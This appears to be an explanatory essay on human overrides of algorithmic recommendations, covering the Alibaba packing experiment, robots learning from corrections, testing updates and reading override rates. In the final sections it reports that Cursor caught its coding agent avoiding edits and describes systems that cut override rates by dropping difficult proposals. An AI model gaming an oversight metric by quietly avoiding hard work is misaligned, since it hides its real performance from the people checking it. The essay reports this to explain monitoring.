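For the orders that the model had picked out, packers switched to a larger box than the one recommended 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for those orders fell by 4.5%. The larger recommended boxes used more cardboard, but the researchers estimated that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

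The improvement in packing time is more convincing than the drop in switches. A system that proposes whatever people would have done anyway will almost always get fewer overrides, whether or not anyone benefits. The company cared about packing time for its own sake, and the comparison with a randomly chosen group shows that the new advice caused the improvement.

Whether a system should drop a recommendation that people don't carry out depends on how much worse the second-best option is. The experiment seems to support doing what Singh and colleagues warn against, since its algorithm gave up on a tighter packing because people wouldn't carry it out. A slightly oversized box wastes some cardboard, so the warehouse has little reason to train packers to do harder packings. A patient who waits months for a heart drug, however, may end up in hospital, so the clinic has good reason to keep proposing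 the drug and help its staff start it.

The redesign also did not address the first cause. When a packer uses a smaller box because a coat folds flat, predicting the switch is a poor substitute for giving the algorithm data on which items fold.

### What robots learn from an intervention, or from its absence

When a person takes over from a robot, the robot can copy the person's actions as corrections, or treat the takeover as a penalty on what it was doing just before. Luo and colleagues use the penalty. Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus to the person's own steps, and they compared copying, the penalty and the bonus in an experiment where four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks.

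The robots that copied the corrections made some progress but also copied their flaws. Those trained with the penalty failed to learn the tasks in the time available, although the penalty had worked for Luo and colleagues on a real robot arm. Those trained with the bonus did best, but the bonus was the researchers' own method and the test was small, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

There is good reason to doubt that robots should copy human corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues looked at about 40,000 steps people took while controlling a robot, and found that fully trained robots usually preferred different actions in the same situations. Both the people and the robots succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so neither was simply wrong. They may have been solving the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A robot that copies every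 correction can learn a muddled mixture of the two.

It is safer to conclude only that the correction was better than what it replaced. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) does this with 876 corrections from 120 people. One set of preference pairs ranks the corrected path above the path the robot had planned. Another set uses the moments before the person stepped in, on the assumption that things were getting worse. The first set was better for working out the person's goal, and the second was good for forecasting when someone would step in. Combining them worked well for both, even with people whose corrections the system had never seen.

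A robot can also learn from the times when nobody intervenes, since the person presumably found its behaviour tolerable. Wang describes earlier work by Spencer and colleagues that uses this as evidence alongside the interventions. A lack of intervention suggests at most that the behaviour was tolerable, and only if someone was watching.

For example, suppose 20% of a robot's moves are bad, and a supervisor who is paying attention stops 80% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. A move she lets pass has about a 5% chance of being bad. If she watches only half the time, the chance is about 13%, but a robot that assumes she is always watching will still estimate 5%.

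People sometimes correct the situation instead of the robot. Earlier methods of learning from corrections assume that the person moves the robot, while *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets the person move objects around it. Someone might slide a glass out of a robot arm's way instead of pushing the arm aside. Similarly, a refund reviewer who notices a wrong delivery date may fix the date, see the proposal change to a refund and approve it. A log of only her final response would show the approval but omit her correction.

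### Testing the new version on known outcomes

After an update, the shop should run both the old and the new version on claims that were not used in training. It should judge the two versions by what the courier or the repair workshop found, not by what the reviewers decided. A system retrained on all 60 reversals is bound to do well on a test of agreement with reviewers, because it was trained to agree with them.

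Only the claims on which the two versions disagree can show which is better. They might disagree on 40 out of 200 claims, with the new version right on 29 and the old one right on 11. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The shop needs to know the correct decision for refused claims as well as paid ones, so it may have to pay to investigate a random sample of refusals.

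The probability estimates need a separate test, because a model can make the right proposals even when its probabilities are wrong. Of the claims it rates as about 55% likely to be false, roughly 55% should turn out to be false. This test would reveal the error in the retrained model, which rates the 12 claims near the old limit as almost certainly honest. It also helps to separately check the groups that an update might have harmed, such as customers with large orders and no contract.

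Old records are less useful when the decision changes the outcome, as with treatment in a hospital. An experiment like the one at Alibaba avoids this problem because the new version makes real decisions for a random share of cases. Experiments can also test the overrides themselves. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this with 32,000 products in 12 countries by blocking some of the prices that staff had proposed in place of an algorithm's. To limit the risk to the business, they blocked only changes predicted to do worse than others, so the experiment can measure the value of those changes but not of staff overrides in general.

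### Override rates by experience

A single override rate combines overrides made for very different reasons. Singh and colleagues propose tracking highly capable clinicians separately from the rest. If the highly capable clinicians override less after an update, the system's proposals have probably improved. If only the others override less, training or extra guidance may be working.

Separate rates also help avoid mistaking a change in staffing for a change in the system. If internists reject the heart drug 15% of the time and new nurse practitioners 80%, as in the earlier illustration, a clinic whose internists answer 100 of 500 proposals would have an overall override rate of 67%. If it hired more internists, who then answered 400 of the 500, the overall rate would drop to 28% without any change in the system or in anyone's behaviour.

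The groups should be based on something fixed, such as years in practice. If the clinic uses the capability model's estimates instead, the results will automatically look good. The model rates people who agree with the system as highly capable, so the high-capability group would have a low override rate by definition.

Singh and colleagues treat both groups reaching the same low rate as a sign of success, but that could equally happen if everyone had stopped checking.

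### Showing dropped proposals again

None of these rates covers proposals the system no longer makes. Because the system can't correct its mistakes about those proposals, Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing some of the low-scoring ones again.

To do this, the system has to log the proposals it considered and dropped, and pick some of them at random to show to reviewers as usual. Suppose a clinic re-shows 200 dropped proposals for the heart drug, and clinicians accept 170 of them, or 85%. The 95% margin of error is

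1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true acceptance rate is probably between 80% and 90%. The system was clearly wrong to drop the proposal if clinicians' acceptance is a fair guide. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, but a clinic hardly needs that precision to see that it has a problem.

A high acceptance rate doesn't always mean the proposals are good, because clinicians who approve nearly everything would also accept 85% of bad ones. To check for this, the clinic can ask some clinicians for their own decision before they see the proposal, and follow what happens to the patients. A low acceptance rate is ambiguous too, because clinicians who couldn't start the drug last year may still be unable to. It would make sense to send part of the sample to experienced staff, or to include the dosing instructions and safety checks a beginner would need to carry out the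 proposal.

Re-showing even a few cases can bring back a good proposal that the system dropped after a run of unlucky rejections. Under Gaikwad and Doke's update rule, a single approval would raise a good proposal's score from 0.58 to above the 0.6 it needs to appear, so the system would start making it again. The clinic shouldn't re-show proposals that are known to be dangerous, and a reviewer must always be able to refuse.

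### What a falling override rate means

An override rate can fall because the proposals are better, reviewers are tired, or the system has stopped making difficult proposals. In this example, a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are bad. Reviewers override 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, so the override rate is 20%. The other columns show three ways that rate could halve.

| | Before | Better proposals | Tired reviewers | Fewer difficult proposals |
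|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Bad proposals | 200 | 67 | 200 | 50 |
| Overrides | 200 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| **Override rate** | **20%** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Bad proposals that get through | 40 | 13 | 120 | 10 |
| Good proposals no longer made | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Override rate if the old version still ran | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

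Tired reviewers let through three times as many bad proposals as before, but the override rate is the same as if the system had improved. A company can distinguish the two cases by planting known errors in the queue. Out of 50 planted errors, attentive reviewers should catch about 40 and tired ones about 20, a difference too large to be due to chance. Tracking review times takes less effort and can also warn of fatigue, especially if reviewers work much faster and override less late in a shift.

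Another good test is to keep using the old version on a small random share of cases, which is in effect what Alibaba did. If reviewers also accept the old version's proposals more readily than before, the update can't be the reason. Either the reviewers have changed or the cases have become easier, and the planted errors can show which.

If the old version's rate stays at 20%, the update made the difference, but it may have done so by making the system drop difficult proposals. To check, the company has to count how many proposals of each kind the system makes per 1,000 cases. Cursor monitored this kind of count and caught its coding agent avoiding edits. Some of the missing 250 proposals were bad, so the company should show a sample of them again before deciding how much it has lost.

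Several of these changes can happen together, and an override rate may also fall because management makes overriding harder. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that warehouse managers bypassed a staffing tool that some said lacked context, and that Amazon then planned to rely on enforcement.

The override rate can rise for equally harmless reasons. Imdahl describes a company whose planners adjusted only 3.5% of the orders its software recommended, though they had to review every one. She and her colleagues predicted which orders a planner was likely to improve and let the software handle the rest, more than 70% of the total. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the orders that still reached them, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements. The company should have expected a higher override rate, because planners were no longer reviewing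 orders they had little chance of improving.
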